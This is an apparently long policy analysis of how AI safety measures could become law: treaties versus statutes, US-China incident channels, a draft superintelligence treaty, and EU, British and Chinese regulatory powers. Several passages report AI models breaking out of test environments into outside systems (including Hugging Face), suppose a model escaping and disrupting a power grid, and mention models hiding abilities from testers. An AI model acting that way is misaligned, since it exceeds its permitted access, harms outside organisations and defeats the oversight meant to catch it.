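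A president who wants an ambitious agreement can usually get a statute more easily than a treaty. In the Senate of January 2027, a statute would need four Republican votes instead of eleven, and the president who negotiated the agreement would have no reason to veto the bill. Congress has sometimes made passage even easier for trade agreements by promising in advance to vote quickly and without amendments.

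Congress has much less control over whether negotiations start. It can recommend an agreement, and such recommendations helped bring about the North Atlantic Treaty. But the Justice Department argues that Congress cannot order a president to negotiate, and one federal appeals court agreed in a case about sea turtles.

### What Congress must be told

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the secretary of state to send Congress the international agreements that do not go to the Senate as treaties. Before Congress tightened the rules in 2022, the act covered only binding agreements, and the secretary had 60 days after an agreement took effect to send it. The secretary must now report every month on agreements that the government finalized the month before, even if they have not yet taken effect, and explain the legal authority for each one.

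The 2022 changes also extended the Act to some political commitments, which it calls qualifying non-binding instruments. A commitment qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee asks about it in writing. In April 2025, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the US arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States. The secretary then sent Congress the diplomatic notes.

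The Act has two gaps that matter for AI. It exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, which are likely to handle many of the most sensitive understandings about AI. It also requires officials to write down the substance of an oral agreement only if the agreement is binding, so two presidents could make an informal promise in conversation and leave no text for Congress to read.

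The State Department must publish most of what it reports within 120 days after an agreement or instrument takes effect, but these reporting and publication rules don't give Congress a veto.

### Does the arms-control statute cover AI?

Under another law, 22 U.S.C. 2573, a president cannot alone commit the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or "armaments" in a militarily significant way. Such a commitment requires an Article II treaty or a statute. President Nixon used a statute in 1972, when Congress approved a five-year freeze on missile launchers by joint resolution.

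The law does not define armaments in terms of AI, and how it applies would depend on the agreement.

- A limit on commercial training would probably fall outside the law, because a chatbot or coding assistant is not a weapon merely because the army could also use it.
- A limit on AI that controls weapons or plans attacks would probably fall within it, if the limit made a real military difference.
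- A general compute cap without a military exemption would be a harder case. It would stop the Pentagon from training large models, and opponents could argue that some commercial models are weapons too, as David Sacks suggested of Claude Fable 5.
- A political commitment would probably escape the law whatever its subject, because it does not create a legal obligation.

The law on how international agreements are approved may make little practical difference to a compute cap, because Congress would have to pass a statute anyway to enforce the cap on American companies. That statute could also approve the agreement.

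### Why a president could sign a limit but not enforce it

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, the president signs an executive agreement with China. Each country promises that for a year, nobody in its territory will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Birch, the hypothetical developer, starts a training run on 100,000 chips the same day and passes the limit about 29 days later.

The president has no general power to stop Birch. The agreement is a promise between governments, and it does not expand any existing statute to let the president cap training. The United States would therefore break its promise at the end of March even though the president wanted to keep it. China could respond by dropping its own limit.

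The president could argue that courts should read older laws broadly because the case now concerns foreign affairs. Three Supreme Court justices took that view of the major questions doctrine in the tariff case. But courts would still have to find language in the Defense Production Act or another statute that allows a compute cap.

Even an Article II treaty on AI training would almost certainly need a statute as well, to set penalties and put an agency in charge. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties bind the United States internationally without becoming law that American courts can enforce. The president had ordered Texas to comply with an international court's judgment, but the Court held that he could not make the judgment enforceable by himself.

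The Paris climate agreement shows what can happen when a government makes an international promise before securing the legal power at home to keep it. President Obama pledged to cut US emissions by 26 to 28% from their 2005 level by 2025. He was counting partly on the EPA's plan for coal plants, but the Supreme Court suspended it two months before the United States signed the agreement in April 2016. Losing the plan did not put the United States in violation of international law, because the emissions target was not legally binding. If a country exceeded a binding cap on AI training, it would be in violation even if its own courts had suspended the rules meant to enforce the cap.

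The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants. The Senate consented to it in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing statute until October 1998, and inspections of American commercial plants started only in 2000. Congress also weakened the inspections by letting the president refuse any that might threaten national security. A government that agreed to data center inspections could face the same delay, and its partners might get less access than they had negotiated.

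The Congressional Research Service notes that most international instruments need no new legislation. The president can stop the government's own training runs or tell CAISI to share testing methods with a foreign counterpart, because the executive branch already has authority over both.

### How a later president could leave

A ratified treaty can be easier to leave than to enter. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) reports that U.S. presidents have regularly withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate since the early 20th century, and that most scholars think this is lawful if the treaty allows withdrawal and Congress has not forbidden it.

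It is unsettled whether Congress can stop a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally. In 2019 Congress required the president to notify it 120 days before starting to withdraw from the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. President Trump started the withdrawal in 2020 without waiting 120 days, and the Justice Department argued that only the president can decide to leave a treaty. In 2023 Congress passed the first statute prohibiting a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally. It requires the Senate's consent or an act of Congress before the United States can leave NATO.

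No court has decided whether such a statute is constitutional. A lawsuit might fail before a judge reached that question, because the person suing would have to show a specific personal injury. An AI company that profited from the end of a training limit would have no reason to sue, and members of the public would have trouble showing that the withdrawal had harmed them in particular.

Executive agreements are easier to leave, especially if no statute governs withdrawal. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, all without a vote in Congress.

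A domestic statute offers better protection. If Congress had made the hypothetical 10^26 limit a federal law, Birch would still be bound by it after a president withdrew from the agreement with China, unless the law itself ended with the agreement. The president could enforce the law less strictly but could not repeal it. Whether a limit on companies survives may therefore depend more on the implementing statute than on the choice between a treaty and an executive agreement.

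### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The United States and China have reached several understandings on AI without a vote in Congress. At a May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The previous official talks were two years earlier, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

The United States and China added an incident channel at their September summit in Washington. The official American summary, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls AI "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term. China's foreign ministry confirmed both the channel and the dialogue in a one-page statement, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

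The channel could help if one country mistook an AI accident for an attack. Suppose one of Birch's models escapes its controls and disrupts a power grid in China. American officials could use the channel to explain what happened and help stop the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

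However, the governments have not explained when they would use the incident channel. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House summary does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. American officials may also not learn of an incident in time, because developers have no general federal duty to report one.

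#### The "minimum guardrails" from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to BigGo Finance, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but had not discussed what this meant. The phrase comes from Trump's account of the meeting, not from an agreed text. He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulations to control and suppress the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the two leaders as taking different positions.

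A day later, Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions and that a human must be involved before any major operation begins, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This appears to go beyond the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean that an officer carefully reviews each target, or only that someone approves a plan that AI has prepared. The promise also does not restrict what companies train or release.

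The Case-Zablocki Act would probably require the administration to report to Congress any written understanding on the dialogue or the channel, because it would be important to relations with China. If the understanding took effect on September 26, the State Department should publish it by January 24, 2027. Congress may never receive a report of the military promise, either because the leaders made it only in conversation or because officials recorded it under the Defense Department's authority, which would exempt it. That exemption could also cover the memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries that the two countries agreed in September to sign.

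#### Will the dialogue last?

The Trump administration has set limits on the talks. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the talks must not drift toward global governance.

A modest dialogue may still be worth having. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' militaries have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such talks can last if officials meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and see a practical benefit.

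China canceled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. A dispute over chips or Taiwan could interrupt the AI talks in the same way, perhaps just when the two governments most needed to exchange warnings. Keeping the incident channel separate from the wider dialogue would help keep it open when meetings are canceled.

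### The Council of Europe's convention

A binding AI treaty already exists, though it does little about the most dangerous models. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day.

The convention comes into force a few months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. None had ratified it by the middle of 2025. The convention does not bind the United States, which has not ratified it. The United States treated the Council of Europe's earlier convention on cybercrime as an Article II treaty, and the Senate consented almost five years after the United States signed it.

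Ratification might not change much for American developers. The convention requires countries to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. Each country can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or take other suitable measures. The convention does not cover national defense, lets countries exempt national security activities and generally excludes research on systems not yet in use. It sets no limit on training compute. Countries must consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses of AI, but each decides for itself.

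### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a likely cause of human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a worldwide coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and his co-authors think learning how could take decades.

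| Clause | What Washington could do now | What it would need from Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Limit training | Stop the government's own large runs | A statute to limit private training |
| Track AI chips | Track exports and ask American owners for reports | A statute to move or continuously monitor private chips |
| Inspect data centers | Admit inspectors to government sites, and to private sites whose owners agree | A statute with a warrant procedure for owners who refuse |
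| Ban dangerous research | Stop funding it | A statute that courts would accept under the First Amendment |
| Keep chips from outsiders | Use export controls and sanctions | Little, if existing powers remain in force |

#### Training limits

The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would start at a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft would let people keep using such models but not train new ones with that much compute.

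The low threshold would make enforcement much harder. The developer with 100,000 chips would pass 10^24 in about seven hours. Someone with only 1,000 of the same chips would pass it in 29 days, so officials would have to watch many universities and small companies as well as the frontier developers.

The draft allows the coalition to change the thresholds later, and Congress would need to decide how a change would take effect in the United States. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as binding domestic law. Congress could solve this by requiring an American agency, in the implementing statute, to adopt new thresholds as regulations.

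#### Chip tracking and inspections

Counting chips is more practical than looking for secret software, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips and few companies make them. The coalition would find existing chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Monitors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

Export license conditions and surveys under the Defense Production Act could help officials find the chips, but would not let officials move a company's chips to another building or install permanent monitoring. If Congress authorized either step, the government might have to compensate the owners.

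Inspections would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. For chemical plants, Congress addressed this by requiring either the owner's consent or a warrant. A similar procedure could work for data centers, but it would need to be fast, because a developer that received two days' notice might be able to delete the records of a banned training run.

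#### Research bans

The draft would restrict research into better training methods, because those methods would weaken its compute limits. It would also ban research that makes the agreement harder to verify, such as research on how to train advanced models with ordinary, untracked chips. Inspectors would look for violations by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

The research ban is the clause most vulnerable to legal challenge. The Supreme Court held in 1957 that an international agreement cannot override the Constitution, so the ban would have to comply with the First Amendment even if the Senate consented unanimously. An act of Congress restricting training experiments that use large numbers of chips would be more likely to survive in court than one forbidding researchers to publish a mathematical idea. But publishing the idea might allow a developer in another country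 to evade the limit on experiments.

#### One vote or two

If the president submitted this agreement as an Article II treaty, it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate and then an implementing statute from both houses. Congress could instead pass one statute that approves the agreement and creates the domestic powers to carry it out, as it has done for trade agreements. That would require fewer Senate votes and avoid a period in which the United States had accepted duties it could not carry out. Senators might object that an agreement this important should be a treaty.

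Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement. They also accept that it would give up America's lead in AI, impose costs on industry and risk exposing sensitive information. They think extinction is bad enough, and likely enough, to justify these drawbacks. Someone who considers that risk remote would probably find a ban starting at 10^24 FLOP far too strict.

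### A conditional treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a milder treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The treaty would also set a compute threshold, but developers could train above it if they accepted close oversight. Auditors would examine the developers' models, information security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

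The two proposals differ mainly in what happens when experts are unsure. Under the Scher draft, a large training run stays illegal until the coalition decides otherwise, while the conditional treaty lets it go ahead until someone finds an unacceptable risk. The conditional treaty would interfere less with harmless models, but it depends on auditors recognizing a dangerous model in time, which is a serious weakness if a model can hide its abilities from testers.

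The conditional treaty would also require less of Congress, particularly if the FRONTIER Act, with its audits and emergency orders, were already law. Congress would still have to decide whether an international network could order an American company to stop. It would be easier for the network to recommend a pause and for an American official to order it under American law, but the United States could then ignore a recommendation it disliked.

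### Are binding treaties worth the wait?

Supporters of a binding treaty argue that neither the United States nor China would accept a costly limit on its own developers without proof that the other was complying. Binding rules worked for intermediate-range missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspectors from each country checked the other's sites. The Senate consented to the treaty less than six months after the two leaders signed it, but negotiations had started in 1981.

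Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, and withdrew in 2019. The treaty's legal force alone did not guarantee compliance once inspections stopped.

Informal promises can work much faster. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and from ground forces worldwide. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Neither leader asked a legislature for approval first, and the United States had finished its withdrawal by July 1992. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, but there were no inspections to settle the matter.

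Those promises were unusually easy to keep. Both governments worried about losing control of the weapons as the Soviet Union broke apart, and both had other nuclear weapons to rely on, so each would have had reason to carry out much of the withdrawal even if the other had cheated. A government would likewise have reason to use an AI incident channel even if the other side broke its promise, since it gains from explaining an accident before the other side retaliates. Governments could also reasonably make informal promises to share test methods and keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons.

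A limit on training is different, because a country that secretly kept going could gain a large advantage over one that stopped. An informal limit could still be useful for a few weeks, for example while both governments investigated a serious accident. But developers would have more and more reason to resume, and each government would want evidence that the other's data centers were still within the limit. There is therefore a strong case for binding rules and inspections during a long pause, and in the United States those would have to go through Congress.

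Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Without any vote, they could define what counts as an incident, set a deadline for each side to report one, and put the promise about military decisions in writing. They could also ask officials to work out how inspectors would verify a training limit, so that a usable plan would be ready if Congress ever became willing to approve one.

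## What agencies can do once a legislature has given them power

A legislature can approve a power long before officials need it. Congress did this for exports when it passed ECRA in 2018, so BIS could restrict chip sales in November 2026 without another vote. The European Union's legislature did the same for AI models in 2024, and officials can now question a developer, test its models and tell it to take one off the market.

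British officials also test frontier models, but only if the developer agrees. In China, ministries can keep an unregistered chatbot from the public under rules that no competitively elected body approved.

### The European Commission's powers over developers

The AI Act applies directly in all 27 EU countries. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, adopted it. They put the European Commission, the EU's executive, in charge of regulating general-purpose AI models, which it does through its AI Office.

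The heaviest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. These developers must assess and reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is presumed to have the capabilities that trigger these duties if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer with 100,000 chips from the earlier examples would pass 10^25 FLOP in under three days.

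The Commission's online edition of the Act sets out its main powers in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

| Power | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand documents and answers | To check whether a developer is complying |
| Evaluation | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts | If the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk |
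| Measures | Tell a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where necessary and appropriate |
| Fines | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | After an intentional or negligent violation |

Under the Act, the Commission may "request" a recall, but it can fine a developer that ignores the request. The maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue, or €15 million for companies with less than €500 million in revenue. A company with €50 billion in revenue could be fined up to €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

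Officials can also ask for much deeper access than an ordinary customer has. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows them to demand the model's weights, its source code and every level of access the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do, which makes it harder for it to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

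The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act do not mention such interim measures, and the Commission wrote the regulation, with the approval of a committee of national officials. A developer could therefore argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power the legislature never granted, but suing would not automatically suspend the order.

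### From dialogue to formal requests

The duties on developers began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. In between, the AI Office held technical discussions with developers about their safety practices. The Commission's guidance page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls these discussions a "first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where discussions are not sufficient.

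The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how much access they gave outside testers. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that a company that ignores a first request does not immediately face a fine. The Commission can then send a second request, and the company can be punished for ignoring that one.

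The next requests concerned the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a separate case in which an Anthropic model got into three outside organizations' systems during testing. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

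Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had used the mildest of them several times and had not fined either company over the incidents.

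#### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents these incidents as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin cites lawyers who think the exemption therefore applies to them.

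The Commission has two possible answers. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were outside the test environment. This second argument is weak, because the drafters had planned trials in mind and neither developer meant its model to leave the test environment. If the courts accept the lawyers' reading, the Commission will have strong powers over models on sale but limited ones over the unreleased models that caused the summer's incidents.

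### Changing the 10^25 threshold

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold as technology changes. It does so by delegated act, a binding measure that can adjust non-essential parts of a law. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law. The US Congress lost the power to block agency decisions this way in 1983.

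The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department only raise its own. The Commission can also apply the heavier duties to a model below the threshold. The EU AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts can start that process by issuing an alert, which requires only a simple majority of the panel, according to the same site's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel held a special meeting about models escaping control on October 9, 2026, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

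However, the EU's founding treaty reserves the essential elements of a law for the legislature. The Commission could lower the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, so that more developers had to assess their risks, but it could not use a delegated act to ban training above the threshold, because Parliament and the Council never decided that large training runs should be illegal. A general compute cap would need new legislation in the EU, as it would in the US.

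### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department. Ministers founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025, when they put more emphasis on crime and national security. Neither step needed an act of Parliament. By the end of 2025, the institute had tested more than 30 models, some before release. It also publishes research on how to test models.

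No law requires developers to give the institute access. It relies on agreements, as CAISI does, and on companies' public promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies promised to be open about their safety testing. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of breaking that promise, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro months earlier without publishing full details of its tests at the time. No regulator had the power to fine the company over this.

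Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Ministers then planned a short bill that would have required developers to give the institute large models to test. In 2025 they postponed that bill in favor of a broader one that would also cover copyright, and they had introduced neither bill by the end of the year.

Labour had won more than 400 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, and the House of Lords can usually delay a bill by only about a year. A US president in the same position might still have needed votes from the other party to end a filibuster. British ministers had the votes but chose to wait, partly because they hoped to attract AI companies and stay close to the Trump administration.

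Parliament has delegated power over technology companies in other areas. The Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, demand information from social media companies and fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. A frontier AI law could give a regulator similar powers.

### China's registration of generative AI services

China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China) and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The rules took effect on August 15, four months after the regulator published a draft. They rest partly on older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, so China's legislature had also given officials power in advance. But its members do not win their seats in competitive elections, and it rarely opposes the leadership.

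The main duty applies to services that the public can use and that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. The company must assess the service's security and file the results with the regulator. The process has several steps:

1. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that cover 31 kinds of risk.
2. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
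3. It checks samples of its training data and shows that the model refuses questions it should not answer.
4. Provincial officials review the filing, often question the model themselves, and pass the case to the national regulator.

Officials can hold up a service by not accepting the company's filing, so filing involves more than sending in a form. They had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. If a company breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, officials can suspend its service, and they can have foreign services blocked. Chinese courts do not hear lawsuits seeking to strike down ministry rules of this kind.

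This system is fast and hard to resist, but the tests reflect what the leadership fears. The first group of risks in the official standard concerns political content, such as material that undermines state power. A model can pass the tests and still be dangerous in ways the questions barely cover. The rules also do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they would not have stopped an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

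Officials who never face voters still have to consider how others will react. The first draft of the 2023 rules would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. After companies and academics objected, the final text required them only to take effective steps to improve accuracy. In December 2023 another Chinese regulator proposed limits on spending in online games. The share price of Tencent, the largest games company, fell by about 12% in a day, and the draft disappeared from the regulator's website within five weeks.

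### One refusal in three systems

Suppose Birch, the hypothetical developer, finishes a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and plans to offer it as a chatbot in the EU, Britain and China on June 1, 2027. Birch refuses to let any government test the model.

| | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials insist on a test? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must Birch pass it before release? | No | No | Yes, to serve the public |
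| What would testers mainly look for? | Systemic risks, such as help with cyberattacks or loss of control | Threats to security | Forbidden content, especially political content |
| Would compulsory testing need a new law? | No | Yes | No |

In the EU, Birch must notify the Commission about the model even before release, because it is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission can then demand access by a deadline. If Birch has €10 billion in annual revenue, it could be fined up to €300 million for refusing, about 11 days' revenue. But the Act does not require Birch to wait for the test, so unless officials have grounds for an urgent interim order, Birch can release the model on June 1 while access is still in dispute.

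In Britain, the AI Security Institute would have to test the public version after release, with its safeguards in place. In China, Birch could not lawfully open the service to the public without registering it, but it could keep using the model internally.

The EU's legislature gave officials the power to require tests in 2024, so compulsory testing there now needs only an administrative decision. In Britain it still needs a political one, because the legislature has not yet decided whether officials should have that power, even though the British institute has one of the most experienced teams of government testers anywhere. Officials can take over such a question once legislators have answered it in general terms, but they cannot give themselves the power. In China, the leadership controls both the legislature and the ministries, so it can grant the power whenever it likes.

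### How legislators can take the power back

The strongest objection to relying on delegated power is that legislators can later weaken it, and they have already changed the AI Act. Separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the proposal made the new date depend on whether technical standards were ready.

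The final amendments moved the deadline to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's edition of the Act included the amendments by July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. Companies that had put off preparing benefited, which gives others a reason to wait in the hope of another delay.

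Lawfare notes that the delay did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which began on schedule. The amendments also ban, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. So the Omnibus is good evidence that legislators will postpone rules that many European businesses find costly, but weaker evidence that they will abandon supervision of a few large developers, most of them American.

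Either Parliament or the Council alone can revoke the Commission's power to move the 10^25 threshold at any time. The Commission's powers to test models and impose fines are harder to remove, because both institutions would have to pass an amendment, which only the Commission can formally propose.

Underfunding could weaken the AI Office without any change to the law. Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In a report cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain called the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. According to Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups later told EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity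 to check claims about computing power and test results. Without enough testers, the Commission could demand a model's weights but have nobody available to examine them.

Political pressure can also keep officials from using a power they still have. In August 2025, President Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. If the Commission recalled an American AI model, European carmakers could face tariffs in response. National governments nominate the commissioners, who would be unlikely to leave that decision to the AI Office's experts.

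## When a measure needs lasting public support

European officials can tell a developer to recall a dangerous model, but American tariffs or a shortage of staff could discourage them. They could more easily resist that pressure if European voters wanted the recall and would notice if it didn't happen. People who want stricter AI safety measures disagree about how much effort to put into winning public support. Some prefer to work quietly with officials and companies, while others want a mass movement.

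Support for a measure is different from salience, which is how much attention voters and the press pay to an issue. A voter can tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules but not consider AI when voting.

### The case for quiet expert action

Agencies can act faster than legislatures. BIS's November 2026 chip rule took effect three days after filing, and Anthropic switched off two models within hours of receiving a letter. California's legislature took more than a year and a half to pass a frontier AI law that the governor would sign. But agencies don't always act quickly. BIS took 18 months to replace the AI Diffusion Rule.

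Low attention may also keep a measure out of party politics. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in September 2026, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. That could change if one party made AI safety its cause. The political scientist Eric Patashnik said on a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that politicians can find it hard to support a policy once people see it as Democratic, even if Republicans once backed it.

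Publicity could also intensify the race to build advanced AI. If campaigners describe the technology as powerful enough to end humanity, some leaders may conclude that their country has to build it first. In September, Roll Call reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had called the industry's warnings overstated and rejected a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China". Johnson might have opposed a moratorium without the warnings, so his remark is only weak evidence that they intensified the race.

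The argument also depends on whether officials can do enough quietly, through measures such as testing by agreement, chip controls and an incident channel with China. Climate policy gives some reason to think modest measures can last. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Costs Come First in a Reset Climate Agenda* that low-cost reforms, such as making emissions more transparent, have the most potential to endure. Incident reports and shared testing methods are similar because they cost developers little.

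A general compute cap or a year-long pause would cost developers a great deal, and officials cannot impose either without a new statute. People who think better testing and faster repairs will control the risks can reasonably prefer that agencies act quietly under existing law, but those who think developers must stop training larger models cannot rely on this, however fast the agencies act.

### The case for mass politics

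Supporters of a mass movement argue that costly limits on a powerful industry pass and survive only when voters care about them. Pepper Culpepper's research is mainly about whether such limits pass, and Patashnik's is about whether they survive.

#### Culpepper on business power

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper 2011) examines the rules on buying and selling companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Voters paid little attention to these rules, and organized managers usually got the ones they wanted. Culpepper calls this quiet politics and attributes the managers' success to skilled lobbying and deferential legislators rather than campaign donations. His main finding, stated in the last chapter, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

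American evidence supports the same conclusion. According to American Affairs, the political scientist Mark A. Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, tended to lose unless the public agreed with it.

Culpepper writes in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) that the public has a limited attention span and can discipline governments on only a few issues. Voters gain influence when politicians think voters are watching, usually because of media coverage. A campaign for AI safety therefore competes for attention with inflation, health care and war.

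Quiet politics can also benefit groups other than companies. Culpepper points to powerful Danish unions, which make deals away from the public too. AI safety groups could try to do the same, but unions can threaten to strike, and most safety groups have nothing comparable to offer or withhold.

#### Patashnik on why reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik followed major American reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airline regulation and other areas after Congress passed them. He found that lasting reforms change institutions and give people a stake in keeping them. Airline deregulation did both, as Kelman (2008) explains in *How to sustain reforms*. It abolished the agency that had defended the old system, bankrupted some of the airlines that had benefited from it, and brought in new ones that depended on the new rules. Investors also paid for routes that made sense only under deregulation.

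Opponents can defeat a reform without repealing it if they pass new policies that destroy its purpose. Patashnik calls this smothering.

New laws are especially vulnerable. On the podcast, Patashnik cited a study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, which found that a federal program had a 4 to 5% chance of being changed or ended in each of its first ten years. If that chance stays constant, about 34 to 40% of programs will be changed or ended within a decade. In Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020), Patashnik also reviewed a study of 111 major repeals, which found that Congress is more likely to repeal laws that one party passed alone, and that the risk of repeal drops sharply after about ten years.

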